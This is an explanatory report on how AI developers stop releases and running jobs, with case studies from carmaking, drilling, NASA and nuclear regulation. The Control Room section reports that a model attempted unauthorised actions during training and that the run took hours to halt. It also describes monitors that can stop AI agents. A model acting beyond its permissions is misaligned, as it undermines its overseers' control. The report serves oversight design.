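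Outsiders have usually tested AI models by sending them questions and reading the answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting assessors inside the company, with much the same access to staff, documents and internal systems as an employee. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In the first trial at an AI developer, in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. A later investigation at OpenAI lasted six days, and the assessors could not question the model involved.

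Companies worry that assessors with this much access will see trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising them, limiting what they take off the premises, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. They would let the company redact sensitive information from a published report, but not remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing. These precautions seem adequate for most purposes, and other industries manage with similar ones.

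Confidentiality is more of a problem for the employee. Korbak and colleagues wrote that after their dismissal, staff who work with outside safety organisations were "left guessing where the line is." OpenAI says its policies were clear and the three had broken them. Whoever is right, an employee is unlikely to take a warning to an assessor if she thinks she could lose her job for it. A company that wants assessors to hear warnings should tell staff in writing what they may show assessors.

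An outsider may also have to rely on the company for the facts. OpenAI proposes to set the capability limits partly with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so nobody else can verify them, and a regulator who had to rely on them would not be very independent.

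Regulators are too slow to rule on a release planned for the next morning. Assessors already working inside the company could respond faster, which is one reason to prefer the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend over occasional visits. But they do not propose giving assessors a veto. Assessors would take serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body. As the assessment system matures, they would eventually be able to go to a government agency if nothing else had worked.

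Outside assessors currently have limited power over releases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as covering access and public reporting, and mentions no power to stop a release. Developers' own frameworks also give them considerable discretion over when to consult outsiders. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible." Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, but annual audits are too infrequent to determine whether each update should be released.

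Requiring outside approval therefore makes most sense for a major new model, because months of preparation leave time for an independent check and a mistake could affect people who never chose to use the product. For routine patches, an outsider would do better to inspect how the company handles warnings and leave each release decision to people who can make it overnight.

### Who can stop a release today

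At OpenAI, management decides whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but it only advises. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. The Preparedness Framework sets out this division of power. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but in August it said it would revise the framework.

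One newer requirement makes it harder for a model to advance through training without review. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It described a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had made part of this compulsory. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions with some independence, now needs an approved safety case.

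The veto in the September guidelines would be the strongest individual power at OpenAI, but it applies to training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover neither internal deployment nor release. Approval for training should not count as approval for release, because a safety case covers only a stated use, and a sealed research environment is very different from the phone of someone in a mental health crisis.

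The other requirement is the safety review between stages, which OpenAI described on 18 November. It lets reviewers delay a release. But OpenAI states only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so an employee cannot be sure that either body has examined a particular update and may want to ask.

Anthropic gives more power to one person. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve releases that fall under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, which on paper is close to a veto. But the officer is also part of the company's management, so this power probably depends on the chief executive's support. The chief executive can presumably postpone a release the officer has approved, and the board supervises them both.

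For a danger outside that policy, such as the wrong insulin doses, the people running the product will probably decide whether to delay it. Google DeepMind has promised to use external evaluations where appropriate, but an employee can't learn from that promise who could stop a release.

| Body | What it can do | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group** | Advise | Leadership |
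| **OpenAI: leadership** | Delay or refuse a release | The board; its committee can delay a release that leadership has approved |
| **OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee** | Delay a release | Probably the full board |
| **OpenAI: reviewers of training safety cases** | Refuse a training run, under the September guidelines | Unclear |
| **Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer** | Refuse approval under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably the chief executive or the board |
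| **Anthropic: chief executive** | Delay or refuse a release | The board |
| **Anthropic: board** | Supervise management and, presumably, order a delay | Nobody inside the company |

Everyone in the table who can delay or refuse a release is a senior manager or a director. An ordinary employee at either company has to persuade one of them.

### Stopping a job that is already running

A company can be good at stopping releases and bad at stopping jobs that are already running, such as training runs, or the reverse. Stopping a release usually leaves things as they are for a while longer, whereas a running job continues until someone interrupts it, and the people involved may have only minutes to decide.

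OpenAI announced a system for stopping jobs, called Control Room, on 9 November 2026. As Raj explains, every research job receives an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission. If someone has stopped the job, the software refuses the request. The rest of the job's program may continue, but it can get nothing more from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the model because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs, which makes that code a poor place for it. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request until the service returns.

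OpenAI says a model stops producing output at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop. The delay exists because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking each one afresh, and the company is trying to reduce it to zero. The 35 seconds are counted from when Control Room receives the instruction, so they don't include the time people spend noticing a problem, arguing about it and deciding to act.

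In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unauthorised activity by a model during training within 15 minutes, and a human responder began examining the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff did not shut the run down until about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. NDTV quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it.

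The delay of two and a half hours was more than 250 times Control Room's limit. A faster switch would hardly have shortened it if people had still been unsure whether to press the switch. The September guidelines might not have helped either, because they call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, and somebody had acknowledged this one. The 30-minute rule from August deals with the problem more directly. If this alert had the highest priority, the rule required staff to pause the run about two hours earlier.

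OpenAI's Control Room may still reduce such delays, because a person no longer has to give every instruction. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model can order a job to stop. It is too early to judge how well this works because, according to CIOL, OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

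Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models it has already released. Neither is used to decide whether a new release should go ahead. OpenAI therefore lets software interrupt a training run on suspicion but gives its employees no equivalent power over a launch.

### A specimen rule for a short hold

A company could let employees stop a release temporarily but not indefinitely. The invented rule below combines an employee's hold with an independent review, and leaves the final decision to management or whoever holds a veto.

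1. **Who may call a hold.** Any employee or contractor who has built, tested or used the new version may place a hold on it by writing to the reviewer on duty. The message must identify the release, the harm she expects, and a check that could show she is wrong. She does not need a manager's permission.
2. **How long it lasts.** The hold lasts for 24 hours from the time of the message. During this period the company may not begin the release or, if a staged rollout is under way, widen it. Another hold on the same release requires new evidence.
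3. **Who reviews it.** The reviewer works outside the launch team, reports to a committee of the board, and earns no bonus for meeting the launch date. After consulting someone who understands the relevant part of the product, the reviewer may extend the hold once, by up to 72 hours, to finish a named check.
4. **Who may lift it.** The reviewer may lift the hold early, and the employee may withdraw it. The launch manager may do neither. The chief executive may lift it only by signing a statement that explains why waiting would be more dangerous than releasing.
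5. **What the company records.** The reviewer records the warning, the evidence, the result of any check, the decision and the reasons for it, with the time of each step. The record also states whether the employee still disagrees, and she receives a copy. If a hold expires before anyone has reviewed it, the board committee must find out why.

The restriction on the launch manager is important. OpenAI uses a monitor that can pause its own staff's long sessions with AI agents, and the user can then resume the session after deciding that the alarm was false. This is sensible when a user is supervising one task, but for a release, the same arrangement would let the launch manager dismiss a warning about the launch.

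The chief executive's exception is for urgent repairs. If hackers are already exploiting a fault and the patch will stop them, even a day may be too long to wait. Requiring the chief executive's signature means they cannot later claim not to have known about the warning, though it doesn't prevent a bad decision.

The company should not penalize an employee who calls a hold on a release because of an honest mistake. Otherwise, employees will call holds only when they are certain, and by then the company probably has enough evidence to stop the release anyway. Inventing evidence would still be misconduct.

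Suppose the engineer places a hold on build 212 at 4 p.m. The reviewer finds a free bench, and the 500 runs begin at midnight and finish at 8:20 a.m. If all the runs are clean, and the reviewer is satisfied that they could have detected a fault common enough to matter, the patch can still go out on time at 9 a.m. If the reviewer needs longer to read the results, the hold expires at 4 p.m. the next day. The patch is then seven hours late, but most of that delay is in daylight, when drivers hardly need their headlights. If the brakes respond late even once, the reviewer can extend the hold for three more days, but has to explain why that is safer than three more nights with the old software.

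## What the power to stop has achieved in other industries

Carmakers and oil companies have long let ordinary workers stop physical work, a power much like the hold in the specimen rule. NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors, instead give employees a formal way to dispute a decision. Both arrangements have been used for years, but it is hard to tell how many accidents they have prevented.

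### Toyota's andon cord

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who notices something wrong can pull a cord that hangs above the line, or press a button. The andon cord takes its name from the signboard it lights up. According to the company's 1992 booklet on its production system, which Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes, and to a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, a pull works like this:

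1. A numbered lamp on the signboard shows which station has the problem.
2. The line keeps moving while a team leader hurries to that station to help.
3. If they solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
4. Otherwise the line stops at the next "fixed position", the point where workers have finished one complete job.

When a Toyota worker signals a problem, the team leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to respond before the line stops at a fixed position, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on Liker and Meier. Waiting until that position lets workers finish their tasks, since an interruption might cause a second mistake. Only one segment of the line stops at first, because small stocks of cars between segments keep the others supplied for up to about ten minutes.

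Pulling the cord is therefore mainly a call for help, but the line stops if nobody comes in time. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a release goes ahead even if nobody answers an employee's report.

Workers use the cord often where they trust the response. Schifferes (2007) reported in *The triumph of lean production* that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it 2,000 times a week. One did so because a seatbelt fitting was not screwed in properly. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. The training firm Gemba Academy, citing the Kentucky plant's virtual tour, gave a figure of 5,000 pulls a day. This is more than ten times Schifferes's figure, so the exact number is doubtful, but both figures are at least 1,000 times Ford's.

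Ford surely had more than a thousandth of Toyota's problems. Schifferes blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Lean Blog recounts a more specific explanation from Liker. Ford had spent a couple of years working with former Toyota staff and had created team leaders to answer the cord. Its finance department then said it would compare the plant with a sister plant that had no team leaders, and might eliminate the role if the comparison didn't show its value. Liker believes the system would have worked with more time, though he admits he can't prove it. A company that employs a reviewer to answer holds on software releases could easily come under the same pressure, because its budget shows the reviewer's salary but not the accidents avoided.

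None of this shows how much safer the cord makes Toyota's cars. Toyota differs from its competitors in many other ways, and workers can only catch faults that are visible from the line. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because a floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Both faults could occur even if workers had fitted every part as the drawings required.

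### Stop-work authority on drilling rigs

In April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing eleven people. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, already allowed any employee to stop dangerous work, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016). But the crew kept working after several hazards and warnings. A federal report listed this among the disaster's contributing causes, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011).

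Three years later the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), made stop-work authority compulsory. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) added it to the safety programme that offshore operators have to run. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, at 30 CFR 250.1930:

- All personnel have the responsibility and authority, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work or refuse a task that creates an imminent danger.
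- The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.
- Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the work must see that it stops safely.
- Work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the danger does not exist or has passed. That decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable.

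The worker can stop the work without convincing anybody first, but one manager can end the stop, and the rule sets no minimum time and requires no independent review. The United Steelworkers, a trade union, asks for a stronger power. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022) defines the power as a right to stop work until someone has thoroughly investigated the hazard and dealt with it. The Chemical Safety Board has also recommended letting workers call in the regulator if a dispute is not resolved.

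Oil companies do not seem to have feared that workers would abuse the rule. Hurwitz, a lawyer who represents the industry, noted that none of the companies that commented on the proposal mentioned disruption or disgruntled employees. This is mildly reassuring about holds on AI releases, but social pressure may do less to discourage needless holds there. An oil worker who stops a job for no reason has to face the crew he annoyed, and an employee who delays a chatbot for a day may never meet the people waiting for it.

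The Chemical Safety Board called stop-work rules "a weak substitute" for involving workers in preventing major accidents, since people can't stop a danger they don't recognise. Most frontline workers on the Deepwater Horizon said they were comfortable identifying hazards, but their supervisors had doubts. "They don't know what they don't know," one person said. Donald Holmstrom, a former senior official at the Board, gave an example in the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018). The crew had to run a pressure test to check that the well was sealed, but procedures often did not specify what result would count as a failure. A worker with the right to stop the job might not have known that the test result was a reason to do so.

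Workers also feared reprisals. In a review of safety culture shortly before the explosion, only 46.3% of participants felt they could report a risky situation they had caused without fear of reprisal. That figure probably overstates the fear of stopping someone else's mistake, because the question was about admitting one's own. Still, one worker said he had seen people fired after a colleague wrote a bad safety card about them, and a worker who has seen that has little reason to trust the rule's promise of no reprisals.

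It is difficult to tell whether the 2013 rule has made rigs safer, because blowouts as large as Macondo are so rare that a decade without one would prove little.

### Why people do or don't stop

A worker who pulls a cord to stop production immediately attracts attention, and will be embarrassed if nothing is wrong. Like an executive who lets a release go ahead, she will probably escape blame if she does nothing and the part fails a year later. Lean Blog argues that the supervisor's reaction decides whether people keep speaking up, especially when the same worker has been wrong twice in a row. Companies often try to overcome workers' reluctance by training them to be more assertive or having them sign a pledge to stop unsafe work. But a pledge can backfire, because after an accident the employer can blame the worker who signed it and didn't stop.

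*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a workplace where stopping was easy. Havinga spent three months at a water company, and the findings on stopping come mostly from his time with six pipe-repair crews. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half of their jobs.

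The crews stopped jobs by calling the dispatcher and saying what the job needed, such as a bigger crew or a different tool. Nobody asked them to justify stopping, and they did not think of it as a safety decision. Formal checklists had much less effect. Havinga saw only one job stopped over a checklist requirement, when a leak turned out to be inside a railway corridor and the crew needed a rail observer. In other cases, crews who could not meet a requirement reasoned that the next crew couldn't either, so stopping would achieve nothing.

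In the study, a stop is any job that a crew did not finish as planned, including some jobs postponed so that residents would have water at dinner time. Most of these stops did not prevent an accident. But they suggest that people readily stop work when they can hand it to someone better placed to do it. The carmaker's engineer might find it easier to write "send build 212 to the night bench team" than "stop the release", though both could have the same effect.

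The crews were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water or when stopping would leave an open hole in the road. Stopping a repair, like stopping the headlight patch, could itself be dangerous.

### Formal dissent at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally somebody has to prove it is safe.

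The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority with no responsibility for the shuttle programme's costs or schedule. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety, and health. Their staff work alongside each project but report through their own chain of command, and the project manager does not control their funding.

A NASA employee who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. If the employee dissents, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take the document to the next level of management in both the project and the technical authority. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, the dissent can go up one level at a time as far as NASA's administrator, and the employee receives the decision and the reasons for it. When a decision puts lives at risk, the technical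 authority must also find the risk acceptable, and the people who will bear it, such as the astronauts, must consent.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle, and that further delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's retirement. The two officials did not appeal because they thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

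The process had clearly improved since Columbia, although it did not give dissenters a veto. The person making the decision knew exactly who disagreed and why, and had a plan in case they were right.

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion" against an agency decision or policy. The agency expects them to try an informal discussion first. A panel, usually of three people, then examines the case and writes a report. The employee can propose candidates for one of the places on the panel. A senior manager makes the decision, which the employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. An employee who objects only to a draft document can refuse to sign off on it and attach the reasons.

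Michael Peck used the programme in 2013. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast near a recently discovered fault. He argued that the reactors should shut down until the operator had shown that key equipment could survive the shaking the fault might cause. The reactors kept running throughout the process. The panel disagreed with him, and in September 2014, more than a year after he filed, the agency rejected his appeal.

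That is far too slow for a disputed patch. But Peck got a say in who reviewed his case and an appeal, neither of which an OpenAI employee with a safety concern is promised. Both would help with disputes that outlast a single release, such as whether a company's tests for flattery are any good.

### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the boosters' rubber O-rings too stiff to seal the joints in time. They recommended not launching below 53°F, the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous flight, and expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F for this launch.

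Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch. A NASA manager said on the conference call that he was appalled by the company's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against it. Another NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that Thiokol was inventing new launch criteria on the eve of a flight. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private for half an hour. One executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection.

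Hot gas burned through a booster joint on the space shuttle Challenger, as engineers had warned it might. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the dispute over the engineers' warning.

The engineers were right, but they had not presented their best evidence. They pointed to O-ring damage on the coldest flight, but NASA's managers knew of damage on a warm one. The commission later compared all 24 earlier flights, which nobody had done that evening, although the figures were available. The O-rings had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged would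 have been about 1 in 300.

### Boeing's 737 factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing builds the 737. In June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, and recommended temporarily shutting down the production line. Pierson told a committee of the House of Representatives in December 2019 that parts were arriving late and exhausted employees were doing jobs out of order to keep up with the schedule. He feared that workers would build defects into the aircraft.

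Campbell could have slowed the line or passed the request to his superiors. Pierson said that when he told Campbell the military had halted operations over smaller problems, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Production continued. Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Pierson had warned about a different danger from the one that caused the crashes, though he is often remembered for predicting them. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. This was a design fault, so a well-rested workforce would have installed the same software. Pierson has argued that production problems could have caused the false readings. In the first crash, Indonesian investigators blamed a replacement sensor that a repair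 shop had miscalibrated. In the second, Ethiopian investigators suspected a manufacturing fault in the wiring, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. A pause at the factory would most likely not have prevented either crash.

Yet the kind of mistake Pierson had warned about did cause an accident five and a half years later. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Renton had not put back the bolts that held it. Everyone survived.

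### Uber's test cars

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving car unit, emailed the head of the unit and other executives to warn that the test cars were routinely in accidents, with one damaged nearly every other day in February. He added that some of the human operators seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained. The executives could have taken the cars off the road that afternoon, but the tests continued. Five days after the email, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Amir Efrati published details of the email in The Information that December.

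The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber's self-driving car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because the software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, who should have braked, was looking at her phone. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car a few months earlier and rarely checked what the remaining one was doing.

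Miller had pointed out the poor supervision that allowed the software fault to kill someone, though he had not identified the fault itself. The NTSB counted Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators among the causes. Grounding the cars for a week would have saved Herzberg, even if nobody had found the fault in that time. The public would have lost very little, since the cars were experimental and nobody depended on them.

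### The warnings nobody remembers

We know about these warnings because people died, so these cases don't show that companies should always stop when an engineer objects. If Challenger had flown safely, the conference call would be forgotten, and Thiokol's engineers might have gained a reputation for nervousness. Discovery launched over objections in 2006 and returned safely, and far fewer people have heard of those objections.

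To learn how often such warnings are right, one would need a list of all of them, made before anyone knew what would happen. The warnings known from disasters are instead found afterward. Investigators go back through a company's emails after a crash and look for someone who was worried, and in a company of thousands they nearly always find one. They may also credit a warning that was close but not quite right, as people have with Pierson's.

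The bias also runs in the other direction. When a worker at Georgetown reports a loose seatbelt and a colleague tightens it, there is no crash to investigate. If Thiokol had held firm and NASA had waited for a warmer day, nobody would have known that seven lives were saved. Successful and mistaken warnings both tend to be forgotten, and the famous warnings are mostly correct ones that managers ignored.

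A safe outcome also does not prove a warning wrong. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the O-ring problem could cost lives. The shuttle then flew safely five times before the Challenger disaster. Each success made the danger look less likely, although a seal with a 1-in-25 chance of failing on each flight would survive five flights more than 80% of the time. Discovery's safe landing is equally weak evidence that its critics were mistaken.

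The famous cases still show how an organisation can lose a good warning, for example when it stops one level below the people who decide. But to estimate the burden of false alarms, companies need to know what proportion of warnings deserve a hold. They can't get that from the famous cases and need records like the NRC's, which include the warnings that led to nothing.

### What carries over to software and AI

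Agreed standards are the feature AI developers most obviously lack. A worker at Georgetown who finds a loose seatbelt bolt doesn't have to argue about how tight it should be. No comparable specification exists for how often a chatbot may encourage a delusion. An employee who objects can therefore be accused of making up a limit, as Mulloy accused Thiokol's engineers of doing the night before the launch. A company can avoid much of this argument by writing down its own limit before testing begins. For example, it could agree that a new version may not be more likely than the old one to encourage users to stop taking medicine.

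Software's lack of licensed engineers matters less than people often suppose. A nuclear reactor's operators hold personal licences from the NRC, and a structural engineer can refuse to seal an unsafe design. Both can point to a duty that outranks their manager's instructions. Few software engineers can, and the American body that sets licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because hardly anyone took it. But most engineers at American manufacturers don't need a licence either, and Toyota's line workers, who can stop the assembly line, have none. AI companies could adopt a stop rule now, without waiting for a licensed profession to develop.

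Tests are easier to repeat on an AI model than on a space shuttle. NASA could not launch Challenger 500 times to see how often the O-rings failed, but a developer can run 2,000 chatbot conversations overnight. A one-day hold can therefore produce much more evidence than it would have at Cape Canaveral. However, it is hard to choose the right conversations. A brake bench imitates a fairly limited set of conditions, while millions of users will type things that no tester thought of. A model may also behave differently in a long conversation than in a short test, so clean results are weaker evidence against a warning about a model than against one about an O-ring.

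An ordinary software release, unlike a rocket launch, can also be reversed. A company that can roll back a hosted chatbot within hours can reasonably release it despite some doubts that should have kept Challenger on the ground. Publishing a model's weights is much more like a rocket launch, so an employee's objection should need less proof to stop it.

The people at risk also differ. Rig workers who stop a job are often protecting their own lives, and NASA's astronauts can refuse to fly. A chatbot's users have no one representing them in the launch meeting and usually don't know there was a dispute. An AI researcher who objects is mostly protecting strangers, at some risk to herself, so she has less reason to speak up than a rig worker does, and the company has to make it easier for her.

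Toyota's most useful lesson for AI developers may be to have people ready to respond before letting workers stop the line. Liker and Meier advise factories not to install the cord that workers pull for help until they have team leaders who can answer it, because otherwise the calls overwhelm everyone. Lean Blog describes hospitals that set up a "stop the line" system for patient safety but sent the calls to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. An AI company that lets staff hold a release at 4 p.m. needs a reviewer who is on duty, knows which expert to call, and can get computing power for the test that night.

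## How to weigh the warning against the cost of delay

Even when a reviewer is on duty and a test bench is free, the reviewer still has to decide whether to hold the engineer's patch. Holding it leaves drivers with failing headlights, and releasing it may make their brakes respond late. Nobody knows how likely the brake fault is, but the procedure below can still lead to a defensible decision, whoever in the company has the authority to make it.

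### From a warning to a decision

The reviewer should first restate the warning as a claim that a test could disprove. "The patch makes the brakes unsafe" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether any result supports it. The engineer and the reviewer could instead agree to test the claim that, on cars running build 212, the brakes respond at least a fifth of a second late after more than one in every 1,000 headlight restarts. The engineer should approve the wording, because otherwise the company may test a different claim from the one she made and conclude that she was wrong.

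Someone outside the launch team then tries to reproduce the problem. That person needs the engineer's logs and should first copy her set-up exactly, then change one thing at a time, starting with the suspect cable. For a chatbot, the people who grade the answers should not know which version produced them. Failing to reproduce the fault is strong evidence against it only if the test was likely to find it.

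Next the reviewer needs estimates of how likely the claim is to be true, how many people a dangerous release would hurt, how many the existing fault hurts each day, and how long a useful check would take. The engineer, the launch manager and the tester should each write down their figures before discussing them, so that nobody just adopts the most senior person's. A range such as "between 5% and 30%" is fine.

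Full release and a full stop are rarely the only choices. The reviewer should list the others before choosing, because people who disagree about the danger may still accept the same compromise.

| Option | Headlight patch | Chatbot update |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged rollout** | Send it to 1% of cars and watch for late braking | Give it to 1% of users and compare their conversations with other people's |
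| **Narrower access** | Send it only to cars that have reported the headlight fault | Keep it out of health apps |
| **Temporary safeguard** | Hold the patch and advise owners not to drive at night | Add a filter that blocks advice to stop taking medicine |
| **Rollback readiness** | Release it after proving that cars can return to the old version | Release it but keep the old version running |
| **Splitting the patch** | Send the headlight repair alone | Seldom possible, because training changes many behaviours at once |

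Each of these measures has a drawback. Many owners will ignore advice not to drive at night, and a filter may block good medical advice along with the bad. Staging can be especially risky for a security patch. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide by American and Australian security agencies, points out that attackers can study a new patch to find the weakness it repairs. They can then attack customers who have not yet received it.

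The reviewer also sets a deadline and decides what will happen if it passes without an answer. The agencies advise companies to write down in advance which error rates they will accept during a rollout, how staff should respond, and when to escalate. A company can do the same for a warning by agreeing, before the bench test begins, which results would extend the hold and which would end it. If the test bench breaks down at 3 a.m., the reviewer should wake someone senior about the headlight patch, because each further night of delay does harm, whereas a new chatbot can usually wait.

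Finally, the reviewer records the decision, the estimates behind it, the options the company rejected and the evidence that would make it reconsider. A year later, someone should add to the record whether the release proved dangerous, because the company will need that history to judge the next warning.

### A worked example

Suppose the carmaker has kept such records for many years. The invented figures are:

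- One patch in 100 is dangerous.
- Releasing a dangerous patch injures 200 people.
- The old headlight fault injures two people a day.
- Engineers warn about 60% of dangerous patches and 3% of safe ones.

Before the reviewer knows whether anyone objects, the patch has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would therefore injure two people on average, which is 1% of the 200 a dangerous patch would injure. The old fault injures two people a day, so the company could justify holding the patch for at most one day.

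Now the engineer warns that the patch is dangerous. Out of 10,000 patches, 100 would be dangerous. Engineers would flag 60 of those and 297 of the 9,900 safe ones. Of these 357 warnings, 60 would be correct, so her warning raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 17%. Releasing the patch now would injure about 34 people on average, as many as the old fault injures in 17 days.

The general rule is:

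*Longest justified hold, in days = chance that the patch is dangerous × injuries if it is ÷ injuries per day of waiting*

If the engineers were more easily alarmed and warned about 30% of safe patches, a warning would mean much less.

| What the reviewer knows | Chance of danger | Average injuries from releasing now | Longest justified hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not yet whether anyone objects** | 1% | 2 | 1 day |
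| **An engineer objects; engineers warn about 3% of safe patches** | 17% | 34 | 17 days |
| **An engineer objects; engineers warn about 30% of safe patches** | 2% | 4 | 2 days |

The company should hold the patch when one of the more careful engineers gives a warning, even though five out of six of their warnings are false alarms. A warning from one of the nervous engineers, who are wrong about 49 times in 50, still justifies testing the patch overnight. A manager who ignores an engineer because "she's usually wrong" can therefore be making a bad decision even if that description of her record is accurate.

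A 17-day hold does as much harm as it prevents, so 17 days is the upper limit and a shorter hold is better. A check that delays the release by one day causes two injuries and prevents about 34. A check that takes 16 days causes 32 injuries to prevent the same 34.

Silence is also evidence. If the engineers have all examined the patch and nobody objects, the chance that the patch is dangerous falls to about 0.4%, which justifies a hold of only ten hours. But in a company where engineers are afraid to object, their silence is almost no evidence that the patch is safe.

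### Two assumptions behind the 17 days

The calculation assumes that the check always finds the flaw if there is one. If it finds dangerous flaws only half the time, the hold prevents half as much harm and the limit falls to about eight days.

The 17-day limit also leaves out the time needed to repair a dangerous patch after the check exposes it, during which drivers still have the old fault. If the repair takes 30 days, the limit falls to about 12 days. If it takes more than 100 days, the old fault will injure more than 200 people before the company has a replacement. Even a patch certain to be dangerous would then do less harm than waiting, so no hold is justified.

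The same figures help in the hardest case, when the test finds no flaw but the engineer is still worried. Suppose the test would have caught 70% of dangerous flaws. A clean result then lowers the chance that the patch is dangerous from 17% to about 6%, and releasing it would injure about 11 people on average. If another quick check could find the remaining flaws, the company should run it. If the only alternative is to spend a month rewriting the patch, the old fault will injure 60 people in the meantime. The company should then release the patch, even though the engineer was right to warn and may still be right about the brakes.

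### Putting lost revenue in its own column

None of these figures includes money. Delay usually costs the company money, and managers will consider that cost whether or not the form has a space for it. Without one, they can get the result they want by lowering the estimated chance of danger. Changing 17% to 0.9% would make even a one-day hold look wasteful, and later readers of the record couldn't tell that the real reason for the change was the launch date.

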